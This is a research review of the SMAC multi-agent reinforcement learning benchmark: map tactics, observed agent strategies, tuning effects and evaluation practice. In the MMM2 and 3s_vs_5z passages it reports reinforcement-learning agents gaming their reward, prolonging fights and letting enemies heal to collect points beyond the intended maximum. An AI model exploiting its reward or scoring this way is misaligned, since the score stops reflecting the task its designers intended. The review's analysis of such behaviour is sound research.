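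On the maps with many Marines, the rule probably wastes much of the team's firepower. A Marine does 6 damage per shot and an enemy Marine has 45 hit points, so eight shots are enough to kill one. On 27m_vs_30m, the rule makes all 27 Marines attack the same enemy. Adding one condition to the rule could redirect the extra Marines to other targets.

Long before SMAC, programmers had written StarCraft combat scripts with rules such as attacking the weakest enemy in range, stepping back while the weapon reloads, and assigning no more shots than a kill requires. Samvelyan and colleagues tested none of these rules, so their result sets only a lower limit on what a script can achieve. A fairer test would have compared the agents with the best of several short scripts on each map.

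Always shooting the nearest enemy is a useful baseline for the learning methods on the maps where that rule did well. It won 90% of its battles on 2s3z, 81% on 1c3s5z and 42% on 3s5z, more than either IQL or COMA on all three. IQL's 75% on 2s3z is therefore weak evidence of teamwork, since the fixed rule won more often.

A map can be hard to learn even when winning takes only simple behaviour. On corridor, the agents can win by standing in the passage and fighting whatever comes through. A programmer who knows the map can script this plan, but the agents have to find it by trial and error, and in 2019 none of the four methods did so reliably. Low scores on such maps are good evidence that they were difficult for the learning methods of the time, but weak evidence that winning takes sophisticated play.

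## The tactics the maps demand and the strategies that win them

Samvelyan and colleagues designed each SMAC map to require at least one of the named techniques that StarCraft players use to win small battles. Trained agents use many of these techniques, but on some maps they win in ways the designers did not plan.

### Focus fire and overkill

Focus fire means that several units attack the same enemy until it dies, then move on to the next. It works because a unit in StarCraft II does full damage until it dies. A Marine with 3 hit points left shoots as hard as a healthy one, so wounding several enemies without killing any does not reduce their fire.

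Suppose a team of five Marines fights five enemy Marines, everyone shoots in simultaneous volleys, and a Marine dies on the eighth hit. If each Marine on the team shoots a different enemy, all five enemies die in the eighth volley, having fired 5 × 8 = 40 shots. If the team focuses its fire, the enemies die one at a time and fire fewer shots. The table gives the number of enemies that fire in each volley, assuming that nobody on the team dies.

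| Volley | Each Marine shoots a different enemy | All five always shoot the same enemy | Perfect focus fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | – | 1 | – |
| 10 | – | 1 | – |
| Total return shots | 40 | 30 | 26 |

The gap between 30 and 26 comes from overkill. After the first volley, the first target has taken five hits and needs three more. If all five Marines fire at it again, two shots are wasted. The same happens with every enemy, and the ten wasted shots make the fight two volleys longer. With perfect focus fire, three Marines finish the first target while the other two start on the next.

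In a small team, most of the benefit comes from agreeing on a target. Overkill matters more as the team grows. If 27 Marines all fire at one enemy, 19 shots are wasted, while the same 27 shots, divided well, could kill three enemies.

Avoiding overkill is also harder to learn, because each agent has to predict how many teammates will choose the same target in the same step. The agents cannot exchange messages, and in most implementations they all use the same network, so agents with nearly the same view tend to pick the same target. This helps them focus fire but makes overkill more likely.

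Concentrating fire has a further benefit against Protoss units, because their shields can regenerate if a team switches targets too early.

### Keeping units alive

A team can also make the enemy spread its damage. When a wounded unit steps out of range, the enemies shooting at it have to find another target, usually a healthier one. The wounded unit gives up a few shots while it walks, but fewer than it would lose by dying.

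In kiting, a ranged unit walks away from its pursuer during the cooldown between shots, when it would gain nothing by standing still. It turns when its weapon is ready, shoots and walks on. A Zealot has to stand next to its target to hurt it, so a Stalker that keeps its distance can deal damage and take very little. A Stalker that turns too early stands waiting while the Zealot catches up, and one that turns too late shoots less often than it could. Rashid and colleagues add that the cooldown's length varies randomly, so a perfectly regular rhythm will sometimes be slightly off.

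Other techniques depend on which units meet. Zealots counter Stalkers, so a mixed team does better if its Zealots take the enemy's attacks while its Stalkers shoot from behind them. Banelings and Colossi damage several units at once, so bunching together is dangerous for the units they attack. Zerglings are weak alone but deadly when they surround a target, and a narrow passage limits how many can reach it.

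### Watching trained agents

Researchers cannot tell from win rates which of these techniques a team has learned, so they also watch the battles. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) described how trained teams played six maps in *SMAClite*, their Python replacement for StarCraft II, which has the same observations, actions and unit statistics. They trained nine methods for up to 4 million steps, picked one successful team per map, and interpreted its play from their own knowledge of the game.

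They also put the same agents into the real SMAC without further training. As a baseline, they tested copies of the agents saved at the start of training. The table gives the average total reward per battle, which is nominally at most 20. IA2C and MAA2C are actor-critic methods; IA2C's critic uses local information and MAA2C's uses central information.

| Map | Method | Trained, in SMAClite | Start of training, in SMAC | Trained, in SMAC |
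|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s_vs_1sc | QMIX | 16.22 | 0 | 11.4 |
| 3s5z | VDN | 20 | 3.09 | 8.96 |
| MMM2 | MAPPO | 24.63 | 1.87 | 6.70 |
| corridor | MAA2C | 20.25 | 3.35 | 4.48 |
| 3s_vs_5z | IQL | 18.1 | 3.13 | 9.33 |
| bane_vs_bane | IA2C | 19.14 | 18.97 | 19.84 |

Training in SMAClite improved the agents' results in SMAC on every map, so some of the same skills work in both games. But on five of the six maps, the agents scored much lower in SMAC than in SMAClite. Their behaviour in SMAClite shows what a team can learn in a game very similar to StarCraft II, though some of it would fail in StarCraft II itself.

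### 3s_vs_5z: kiting and memory

The designers intended the three Stalkers to lead the five Zealots around the map and kill them one after another. This retreat takes 100 steps or more. Each step covers eight game frames, or half a second at normal speed, so the retreat lasts at least 50 seconds.

Michalski and colleagues watched IQL agents kite the Zealots. The Stalker with the least health stood behind the other two whenever the team stopped to shoot. Once few Zealots were left, the Stalkers became less careful and stood still to finish the fight. Michalski and colleagues think this is because the reward does not penalise deaths and the risk of losing was low by then.

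Kiting is also the clearest case of a tactic that needs memory, since QMIX agents without a recurrent network did not learn to kite effectively. That experiment covered one method and two maps. Zawalski and colleagues tried a simpler form of memory on more maps by giving each MA-Trace agent its last few observations along with the current one. This hardly changed the results on most maps, but it made learning faster on 2c_vs_64zg and much faster on corridor, where the winning strategy includes a long wait. On 5m_vs_6m it made training less stable and less effective. Memory therefore helps on maps where timing matters, but the extra input can hurt learning on others.

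### corridor: a wall, a decoy or a sacrifice

On corridor, the designers meant the Zealots to wall off the narrow passage so that the Zerglings could not attack from several sides. Ellis and colleagues later described the map in the same way.

The MAA2C team in SMAClite came close to this plan. Its Zealots fanned out into a line, and the Zerglings crowded against the front, where only some of them could attack. The team scored 20.25 points in SMAClite but only 4.48 in SMAC, barely more than the untrained agents. Michalski and colleagues observed that Zerglings in StarCraft II are much better at getting round such a line, probably because StarCraft II's movement rules suit combat better than SMAClite's general-purpose collision avoidance.

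The MA-Trace agents that Zawalski and colleagues trained in StarCraft II found a different solution, in which the team split into two groups. The stronger group hid in a corner and killed the few Zerglings that came its way. The other group, one or two Zealots, drew most of the Zerglings to the opposite side and died there. The surviving Zerglings then moved to the far end of the arena and stopped, and the hidden Zealots attacked them from behind and killed them one by one.

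A decoy also appears in *S2RL* (2022), which introduces a method for making agents attend only to the most relevant units. In the battle it illustrates, one Zealot leaves the team and keeps moving so that its pursuers rarely hit it. Three others focus their fire, and a fifth attacks a distant Zergling to help the decoy. The paper concludes that the Zealots would lose if they gathered together, which is nearly the opposite of the designers' advice. This single battle shows that a decoy can work, but the paper does not show that a wall fails, because it does not test a team that holds the passage.

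A decoy that dies gives up its future attacks, but it can learn to do this because the whole team shares the reward for the Zerglings that the others kill. The strategy also depends on an opponent that chases the decoy and then stands still, whereas a human player would probably look for the missing Zealots.

### 5m_vs_6m: no single trick

The map 5m_vs_6m has no trick of its own and demands precise control instead. The focus-fire calculation shows why.

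The five Marines need 48 hits to kill all six enemies. With perfect focus fire and no losses, this takes ten volleys, and the enemy fires 36 shots in return. Each Marine can survive seven hits, so the team can take at most 35 without a loss. Even with perfect targeting, the team can avoid losing a Marine before the last volley only if the enemy's shots fall almost evenly on all five. If the Marines always shoot the same target, they waste hits on overkill and the enemy fires 42 shots, more than the team can take without a loss.

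At the other extreme, if the enemy also focuses its fire perfectly, the five Marines die within nine volleys and kill only three of the six. The team therefore has to pull back its wounded to make the enemy change targets, as well as focus its own fire. In a real battle the Marines can also gain an advantage from positions where some enemies are still out of range.

This plausibly explains why QMIX and VDN both stopped improving at about 70% in 2019. A team slightly worse at either skill loses a Marine early, and each early loss reduces its fire and leads to further losses.

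### 6h_vs_8z and 2c_vs_64zg: when the named trick is not enough

The tactic named for 6h_vs_8z is focus fire, but the scripted rule from the launch experiments, which only focuses fire on the nearest enemy, never won there. The six Hydralisks must therefore do something more, such as choosing better targets, dividing their shots or backing away from the eight Zealots between shots. MAPPO's high win rate on this map shows that a team can learn what is needed.

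The 2c_vs_64zg map is meant to test positioning. Each Colossus attack can hit several Zerglings, so which Zergling is targeted matters less than where the Colossi stand and how tightly the Zerglings bunch up. Colossi can also escape by walking up and down cliffs that Zerglings have to go around.

Several visibly different strategies win on 2c_vs_64zg. *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) found them by training one team after another and requiring each to differ from all the earlier ones. A team receives the normal reward for a battle only if its actions would have been sufficiently unlikely under the earlier teams' policies. Otherwise it receives a bonus for being different.

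The method's basic score measures variety by comparing the probabilities of individual actions, so it can separate teams that play the same way, such as two teams of Colossi that attack different Zerglings in the same cluster. To counter this, the method can add a second bonus for earning rewards that a model trained on the earlier teams' battles fails to predict.

### MMM2 and 3s5z: mixed armies

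On maps with several unit types, a team must also decide which enemies to attack first and which of its own units to protect. On 3s5z, which is labelled Easy, the VDN team in SMAClite attacked the enemy Stalkers first because they deal more damage per second than the Zealots. Its own Zealots moved slightly north and its Stalkers slightly south. This drew the enemy Stalkers' fire onto the Zealots, which can take more hits, and gave the team's Stalkers room to manoeuvre. Wounded units also backed away at about the right moment and let healthier teammates take over.

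On MMM2, the MAPPO team concentrated its attacks on the enemy Marauders, which hit hardest. It moved its Medivac behind the other units as soon as the Medivac lost health, because the enemy targets it first. The map seems designed to teach both tactics.

The same team also left the enemy Medivac alive until the end. The Medivac healed the other enemies, the agents damaged them again, and each repetition earned more reward. Sometimes the agents stopped shooting to give it time to heal. They averaged 24.63 points this way, when 20 should have been the maximum.

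Michalski and colleagues believe this could not happen in SMAC, where the reward code subtracts any health the enemy regains. In SMAClite they counted only the damage done, because they thought SMAC's subtraction was a mistake that might confuse learning agents. Their explanation does not fit all the evidence from SMAC, since agents there did gain reward from the Zealots' regenerating shields on 3s_vs_5z. Still, it may explain why the same MAPPO team earned only 6.70 on the real MMM2.

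### bane_vs_bane: an easy win

The bane_vs_bane map is again meant to test positioning. In SMAClite, the IA2C team's Zerglings ran west, away from the enemy Banelings, while the team's own Banelings charged forward and exploded when enemies surrounded them. The Zerglings then came back to kill any surviving enemies.

This looks like an elegant division of labour, but a team hardly needs it to win. The agents saved at the start of training already averaged 18.97 points in SMAC. Victory on this map is worth about 3.2 of the 20 points, so a team that loses can earn at most about 16.8. To average 18.97, the nearly untrained agents must have won roughly two battles in three at the least. (Zerg units slowly regain health, which can shift these totals a little.)

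This also helps explain IQL's 99% on the map in 2019. If nearly untrained agents win most of their battles, a simple method can succeed by improving only slightly. The scripted rule scored only 43%, possibly because it sends all the Zerglings at one target, where an exploding Baneling can hit many of them.

### Do the agents need different jobs?

Several research groups have asked whether teams learn faster if training encourages agents to specialise. *ROMA* (Wang, Dong et al., 2020) trains agents to develop roles that can change during a battle. Agents with similar roles share more of what they learn, and agents in different roles tend to handle different parts of the task. The method improved on the best previous SMAC results.

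*RODE* (2020) describes a related method that first groups actions by their effects. On corridor, it found three groups without human guidance: moves towards the enemy, moves away from it, and attacks. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, it separated attacks on Stalkers from attacks on Zealots. Each role then allows only some of the groups, and an agent keeps the role it picks for several steps. An agent in a retreating role therefore keeps retreating, whereas an agent exploring at random might step back and then forward again.

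The method did best on all nine Hard and Super Hard maps, with the widest margins on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. On the Easy maps it usually learned more slowly than the other methods. In a further experiment on the three hardest maps, it was about as good as QMIX when its roles allowed every action, and no better than QMIX when its roles were random groups of actions. The gain therefore came from grouping actions by effect. This experiment supports the idea that poor exploration made these maps hard more strongly than the 2019 results do, because it changes how the agents explore while keeping most of the method the same.

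*Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes a more direct approach by rewarding agents for behaving differently from one another. The 2021 paper reports clear gains over earlier methods on corridor, MMM2, 6h_vs_8z and 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but none on 5m_vs_6m or 3s_vs_5z. It suggests that those two maps call for agents that all behave alike. That can't be quite right, because Michalski and colleagues saw Stalkers on 3s_vs_5z take different positions according to their health. Perhaps the earlier methods had already found the main tactic there, leaving little for extra variety to add.

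Specialisation does not require special training, either. The MA-Trace agents that divided into bait and ambush groups on corridor shared one network and received no identifying numbers. Their different positions and observations were enough for them to choose different actions. Zawalski and colleagues tested adding these numbers and saw only minor improvements.

In *Escaping Local Views*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much agents rely on each teammate during a battle. They trained agents whose networks weight each teammate's information by how strongly it bears on the agent's own choice. In one SMAC battle, the agents retreated together, gathered into a tight group to counter-attack and finally split up, with one chasing an enemy while another supported it from a distance. The supporting agent weighted its two teammates almost equally at the start (0.502 and 0.498),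 but its weight on the pursuer rose to 0.541 during the chase.

That is a small shift, and it describes the network's internal weights in a single battle. To show that the supporter depended on the pursuer, an experiment would have to change the pursuer's behaviour and check whether the supporter reacted. The method also appears to combine information from all the agents while they are acting, which departs from SMAC's rule that each agent act only on its own observations.

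### How much a win proves

If only one tactic can win a map, a high win rate is good evidence that the agents have learned it. The strongest example is 3s_vs_5z, where the Stalkers lose any close fight and the scripted rule never wins. But the belief that a map has only one solution comes from its designers, who also expected agents to win corridor by forming a wall. A team that wins 90% of its battles on corridor may have learned to hold a passage, sacrifice a unit or lead a crowd of Zerglings in circles.

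Each battle on a map starts from the same position, so a team that seems to be using a recognisable tactic could be winning by repeating a sequence of moves that happened to work, without responding to the enemy at all.

Agents can also be skilled despite a low win rate. On 3s_vs_5z, the MA-Trace agents' win rate fell and became unstable once they began keeping the Zealots alive to earn extra reward. This required three Stalkers to survive against five Zealots for a long time, so the agents may still have kited well in battles that counted as defeats.

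Changing the battle tests more directly whether a skill is real. *RODE* took a team trained only on corridor and placed it on new maps with more Zealots and Zerglings. Each agent observed only its nearest allies and enemies, so its observation stayed the same length. The method used a small sample of new battles to work out which of the added attacks resembled the old ones, but the policy received no further training. With three times as many agents, the team still won about half its battles. It could not have done this by replaying moves that fitted six Zealots and 24 Zerglings, although the experiment does not show which winning strategies it had carried over.

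## How win rates rose and how far they can be compared

In the 2019 launch experiments, no learning method won more than 3% of its battles on corridor, 6h_vs_8z or 3s5z_vs_3s6z. In papers from 2021, IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX each passed 80% on all three maps. QMIX was the same algorithm as in 2019 but used different settings. Longer training also raised the scores, and some researchers ran an easier version of the game. A higher win rate in a later paper is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

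### Independent learners catch up

In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained IPPO on 16 maps and found that it matched or beat QMIX on several hard ones, even though its critic uses only a single agent's observations and QMIX uses the full state in training. After 10 million steps, IPPO's median win rate was 90% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 80% on corridor and 60% on 6h_vs_8z.

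They describe their tuning as mild, and their published settings support this. The settings listed for 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_5z, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor are identical except for the training batch size, which varies with the number of agents at 512 samples per agent.

Clipping, which limits how far one update can change the policy, was the part of PPO that mattered most. Without it, the method did poorly on all six maps tested. Lowering the learning rate instead did not restore performance, so clipping does more than slow learning down. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suspect that it reduces non-stationarity by preventing each agent's teammates from changing their policies abruptly.

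At the time, global information seemed to make PPO worse. Another group had reported that MAPPO won 0% of its battles on corridor and 9% on 6h_vs_8z. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also found that their own version of PPO did much worse than IPPO on hard maps when its critic received the full state. A year later, Yu and colleagues reported that MAPPO won 100% of its battles on corridor and 88% on 6h_vs_8z.

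The table gives their results on the Super Hard maps and 5m_vs_6m. Each figure is the median of six seeds after up to 10 million steps, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Map | MAPPO | IPPO | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 89.1 (2.5) | 87.5 (2.3) | 75.8 (3.7) |
| MMM2 | 90.6 (2.8) | 86.7 (7.3) | 87.5 (2.6) |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 84.4 (34.0) | 82.8 (19.1) | 82.8 (5.3) |
| 27m_vs_30m | 93.8 (2.4) | 69.5 (11.8) | 39.1 (9.8) |
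| 6h_vs_8z | 88.3 (3.7) | 84.4 (33.3) | 9.4 (2.0) |
| corridor | 100.0 (1.2) | 98.4 (3.1) | 84.4 (2.5) |

*Test win rates in percent.*

Implementation details plausibly explain why MAPPO failed in one paper and won in another. SMAC's global state omits facts that matter to a particular agent, such as which enemies it can attack and how far away they are. Yu and colleagues gave the critic both the global state and the agent's own observation. MAPPO did worse on the harder maps when the critic received only the global state, and worse still when it received all the agents' observations joined together, especially in large teams. Zawalski and colleagues had found joined observations slightly better than the state on most maps, so the best input seems to depend on the rest of the method.

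Dead agents caused another problem because the critic receives an unusual mixture of blank and normal features for them, and on most maps an agent is dead in about 20% of the time steps. Replacing this mixture with an input that is blank except for the agent's number improved the results. Making fewer passes over each batch of battles also helped. Fifteen passes led to consistently weaker policies, with the worst results on MMM2 and corridor.

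Letting all the agents share one network had the largest effect. With a separate network for each agent, MAPPO's win rate fell from 88% to 11% on 6h_vs_8z and from 91% to 13% on MMM2. These drops are larger than most of the gaps between algorithms.

### How much global information adds

In Yu and colleagues' tests, win rates averaged over the benchmark's 14 maps were 95.7% for MAPPO, 92.7% for IPPO and 81.5% for QMIX. A second version of MAPPO, whose critic received the same information with some features repeated, averaged 92.8%, about the same as IPPO. Removing the repeated features therefore made as much difference as adding global information.

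Global information added little on 13 of the 14 maps. The main exception is 27m_vs_30m, where both versions of MAPPO beat IPPO by at least 16 points. A critic that receives only one Marine's local observations may be poor at estimating how a battle among 57 units will turn out.

IPPO's success on SMAC is surprising, because the theory of Dec-POMDPs gives good reasons to expect independent learners to fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that SMAC battles avoid the hardest form of coordination, in which several agents must choose the right actions at the same moment or be penalized. A battle lasts many steps, so a team can build up a joint attack one agent at a time. The researchers also confirmed that IPPO fails on a small game with such a penalty. IPPO's results on SMAC are therefore evidence about the maps as well as the method.

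### Retuning QMIX

In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Hu, Harding and colleagues kept QMIX's algorithm but changed its settings. They trained for 10 million steps and collected battles from eight copies of the game at once.

They first changed the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into adjustments of the network's weights. Replacing the usual RMSProp with Adam raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points. They also added eligibility traces, which base each learning target partly on the rewards from the next several steps and less on the network's early, unreliable estimates. A moderate amount sped up learning, but too much made QMIX unstable.

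Exploration mattered most on the maps that the 2019 designers had suspected of being hard to explore. Phasing out random actions over 500,000 steps instead of 100,000 raised the win rate by 38 points on 6h_vs_8z and 23 on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, but phasing them out over a million steps made training collapse. A wider network added another 18 points on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

Hu and colleagues first tuned QMIX separately for every map. They then looked for one set of settings per algorithm, using only 5m_vs_6m and 3s5z_vs_3s6z for the search, and applied it to the other maps. (For 6h_vs_8z they kept the longer exploration period.)

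| Map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for each map | QMIX with common settings | VDN with common settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5m_vs_6m | 84 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| MMM2 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 | 93 | 75 | 43 |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0 | 93 | 84 | 87 |
| corridor | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98 |

*Test win rates in percent.*

In 2019, VDN, which only adds up the agents' values, won at most 1% of its battles on each of MMM2, 27m_vs_30m and corridor. It later won at least 96% on each. QMIX's mixing network still gave it a clear lead over VDN only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z.

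The same study included three successors of QMIX: Qatten, QPLEX and WQMIX. Their inventors had reported that these methods beat QMIX on SMAC, but with comparable tuning, none of them did so on average. Over the nine SMAC maps, QMIX averages 94%, VDN 90% and the three successors between 90% and 93%. Some of the original comparisons had also been uneven. For example, QPLEX's mixing network had 476,000 parameters, while QMIX's had 41,000.

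Hu and colleagues attribute these results to how SMAC rewards a team. Points for damage can be credited to the agents that dealt it, points for a kill to the agents nearby, and points for victory to everyone. If the reward can be divided this easily, a method gains little from being able to represent more complicated payoffs. Overkill is a plausible counterexample, but VDN's high scores suggest that it rarely decides a battle.

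Equalising the settings can itself be unfair. The study cut the critic of one algorithm, LICA, from about 30 million parameters to 389,000, and LICA then averaged a 24% win rate on the nine maps. LICA may need the larger network, so the experiment supports the claim that QMIX is still competitive more strongly than the claim that any particular rival is bad.

Searching equally many combinations of settings for each algorithm does not make tuning fair if the search misses the settings that matter on a map. Yu and colleagues searched as many combinations for QMIX as for MAPPO, and measured a 9% win rate for QMIX on 6h_vs_8z. Hu and colleagues' QMIX won 84% there with common settings.

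A researcher who compares a new method with QMIX at its old settings could therefore report a gain of 90 points on corridor, although retuning QMIX would have produced the same gain. Many of the improvements that papers credited to new algorithms probably came from tuning. Only experiments that change one component at a time can separate the effect of tuning from that of the algorithm.

### Which maps still separate methods

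By 2021, most maps had little room left for improvement. MAPPO, IPPO and QMIX each won at least 95% of their battles on 12 of the 23 maps that Yu and colleagues tested. Hu and colleagues compared QMIX, VDN and the three successors on nine maps. The five algorithms' win rates were within five points of one another on seven of those maps, including 5m_vs_6m, where all five scored exactly 90%. The gaps were larger on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z.

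Several years later, some methods still failed completely on 3s5z_vs_3s6z and 6h_vs_8z. In the tests reported in *AIR* (Zhou, Zhang and Fan, 2024), these included RODE and two other methods built to improve exploration or specialisation. AIR adds a new way of exploring to QMIX. A classifier learns to recognise each agent from its behaviour. To explore, agents favour actions that the classifier would not associate with them. They can later favour actions that make them easier to recognise, which encourages specialisation. AIR had the best results on five of six Hard and Super Hard maps and came second to RODE on corridor.

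RODE's own published medians on those two maps were 97% and 78%. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 25 and 37 points, so chance may explain part of the contradiction. Differences in the code or settings may explain the rest.

Zhou and colleagues also trained ordinary QMIX with the two exploration lengths from the earlier study. The longer one did better on 6h_vs_8z but failed completely on corridor. So the hardest maps can still be used to separate methods that adapt from methods that need different settings for each map. That comparison is useful, but it differs from testing whether a method can learn to win a map at all.

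Zhao and Xie (2025), in *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested their method, MACA, on five SMAC maps, none of them Super Hard. MACA estimates an agent's contribution in three ways at once: alone, as part of the whole team, and together with the teammates it is most closely linked to. On four of the maps, MACA and its best rival both won at least 95% of games and finished within four points of each other. On the fifth, 5m_vs_6m, MACA won 87% and IPPO, the next best, won 78%.

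### What a win rate can resolve

The standard SMAC test consists of 32 battles, so each win adds 1/32, or about 3.1 percentage points, to the score. In published tables, one method often scores 96.9% and another 100%, which is a difference of one win (31 versus 32).

Measured win rates also vary by chance. If a team wins each battle independently with probability p, the standard error of its win rate over n battles is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.9 and n = 32, this is √(0.09/32) ≈ 0.053, or 5.3 points, so such a team could easily score 84% or 97%.

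Suppose one team truly wins 90% of its battles and another wins 85%. With one test of each team, the standard error of the difference in win rates is about 8 points, more than the real gap of 5. Each team would have to fight about 350 battles before the gap reached two standard errors. Most differences between leading methods on the easier maps are smaller than this gap.

Researchers also combine their test results in different ways. Suppose all five runs of a method have a true win rate of 90% throughout the last 25 tests. Under the 2019 rule, which reports the highest median, the score will almost certainly be at least 93.8% and has about an even chance of being 96.9% or higher. Yu and colleagues instead took the median of each run's last ten tests, which would usually give about 91% for the same agents. Hu and colleagues reported the best median, so their scores of 100% probably have some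 of the same upward bias as the 2019 scores.

Running more test battles does not reduce the differences between training runs. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO has a median of 84.4% and a standard deviation of 34 points. One run that never wins and five that each win 84% would produce almost exactly this standard deviation. The failed run would hardly affect the median, which depends only on the middle runs. For the same reason, RODE has a median of 100% on bane_vs_bane despite a standard deviation of 46 points, which is possible only if some of its runs lost most of their battles.

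The median of five or six runs shows what a typical successful run achieves. Someone who plans to train a team only once also needs to know how often training fails, and five or six runs give only a rough estimate.

### What 75 papers reported

Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, examined the evaluation methods of 75 papers on cooperative multi-agent learning from 2016 to 2022. SMAC was the most common environment, used in 37 papers, and QMIX was the most common algorithm, used in 35. Because so many papers used QMIX on the same maps, their QMIX scores should have agreed fairly well.

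Reported win rates differed widely between papers on several maps. On MMM2, Gorsane and colleagues traced some of the variation to training length and game version. Papers that matched on both, and on every other detail they disclosed, still gave different win rates for QMIX, so the remaining causes must lie in details the papers left out.

The table lists how many of the 75 papers included particular information or practices.

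| Information or practice | Papers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 65 |
| Number of independent runs | 53 |
| Any measure of spread between results | 49 |
| More than one environment | 38 |
| Public code | 36 |
| An experiment that removes parts of the method | 33 |
| Number of episodes in each evaluation | 26 |
| How often evaluations took place | 20 |
| A statistical test | 1 |

About a third of the papers gave no measure of uncertainty, and 37 used only one environment, which for 13 of them was SMAC. The sample includes papers from before SMAC existed, so the table describes the whole field, not just SMAC research.

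The number of runs had also fallen. Researchers who used battles from the original StarCraft commonly reported 10 to 20 runs. SMAC replaced those less standardised experiments and is the most popular benchmark in the field, but SMAC papers usually report about five runs. StarCraft II takes more computation to run, which probably explains much of the decline.

Ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, had become more common, but about 40% of the papers from 2021 still had none. Their readers could not tell whether the new idea or some incidental setting had produced the gain.

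### Choosing the maps

Researchers can also influence a comparison by choosing the maps. Across the 75 papers, Gorsane and colleagues counted 39 SMAC scenarios, more than the 23 in the repository, and half of the 39 appeared in only one or two papers. Most papers used only a few scenarios, and most gave no reason for choosing the less common ones.

To see how much the choice of maps could matter, they reanalysed the raw data from the 2019 launch. With all 14 maps included, QMIX beat VDN, as the original paper had concluded. When they kept only one Easy map (2s_vs_1sc), three Hard ones (5m_vs_6m, bane_vs_bane and 3s_vs_5z) and two Super Hard ones (corridor and 6h_vs_8z), QMIX's lead disappeared and VDN appeared to learn faster. The final scores from 2019 average 65% for QMIX and 53% for VDN on all 14 maps, but 58% and 59% on these six.

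This selection leaves out 2c_vs_64zg, 27m_vs_30m and MMM2, where QMIX had its largest leads, although it looks varied and six maps is a normal number for a SMAC paper. An arbitrary selection would seldom be so unfavourable to QMIX, since VDN's average 2019 score matches or beats QMIX's in only 125 of the 3,003 possible sets of six from the 14 maps, or about 4%. Biased selection is mainly a risk when researchers choose their maps after seeing the results, or keep the maps for which they designed the method.

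### Two versions of StarCraft II

Blizzard kept updating StarCraft II after SMAC's release, and researchers do not all use the same version. The early SMAC papers used version 4.6, usually 4.6.2. Hu and colleagues used 4.10 and warned that their results were not directly comparable with earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues chose 4.6.2 and described 4.10 as simpler.

Untuned QMIX had a win rate of 69% on MMM2 in 2019 and 98% in the later study. The newer version of the game may explain part of the rise, but Hu and colleagues also trained with larger batches and for more steps than was usual in 2019. Isolating the version's effect would require running the same code with the same settings on both versions.

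But the easier version cannot explain the rise on the hardest maps. Under version 4.10, QMIX before tuning still won 0% of battles on corridor, 0% on 6h_vs_8z and 3% on 3s5z_vs_3s6z. The tuned agents won at least 93% of the same battles on all three maps.

Differences in training length also distort comparisons. When Yu and colleagues stopped MAPPO after the number of steps used in RODE's experiments, it won 52% of its battles on MMM2 instead of 91%. A reader comparing either figure with another paper's score needs to know how long each method was trained.

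### A standard protocol and its limits

Gorsane and colleagues proposed a default procedure that others could adopt without designing their own.

| Step | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Training | 2 million steps for methods that reuse old battles, such as QMIX; 20 million for methods that learn only from recent ones, such as MAPPO |
| Runs | 10 independent runs for each method on each map |
| Regular tests | 32 battles every 10,000 steps |
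| Final test | 320 new battles with the best policy found during training |
| Results for one map | Mean return with a 95% confidence interval, as well as the win rate |
| Results across maps | Interquartile mean with a 95% confidence interval, and the probability that one method beats another |
| Publication | All settings, code, raw data, and experiments that remove parts of the method |

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. It ignores extreme results, as the median does, but uses more of the data. The bootstrap produces the confidence interval by repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing runs on each map and recording how much the average varies.

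The final test corrects the bias of the 2019 rule. A lucky test may still get a policy selected, but the policy then plays 320 new battles, which that luck does not affect. For a policy with a true win rate of 90%, the standard error of the final test is about 1.7 percentage points.

The protocol is also open to question because it allows MAPPO ten times as many training steps as QMIX, on the argument that both take about the same time on a modern simulator. This suits a researcher who can run simulations quickly, but comparing how much each method learns from the same experience would require giving both the same number of steps.

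The protocol also rescales each map's results so that the worst method scores 0 and the best scores 1. If every method earns between 19.8 and 20 points, the rescaling stretches that trivial gap across the whole range. Adding one very weak method would squeeze the others together near the top. On saturated maps, the rescaled score depends more on which methods were included than on how well they played.

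Computing time is another obstacle. Ten runs per method instead of five would have doubled the computing time of the 2019 comparison to between 4,480 and 8,960 hours, not including the longer training for MAPPO and IPPO.

Gorsane and colleagues also asked environment designers to prescribe a fixed set of maps and track the best results. Without a fixed set, even careful researchers can produce tables with few maps in common.

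### Practice since 2022

The two later papers follow some of this advice. Zhou and colleagues state their game version, show the spread between runs, test more than one environment, and check that a larger network does not explain AIR's advantage. Zhao and Xie also use several environments, and they put all the methods into the same MAPPO code so that, as far as possible, only the calculation of each agent's contribution differs. They apply a statistical test, which only one of the 75 earlier papers had done.

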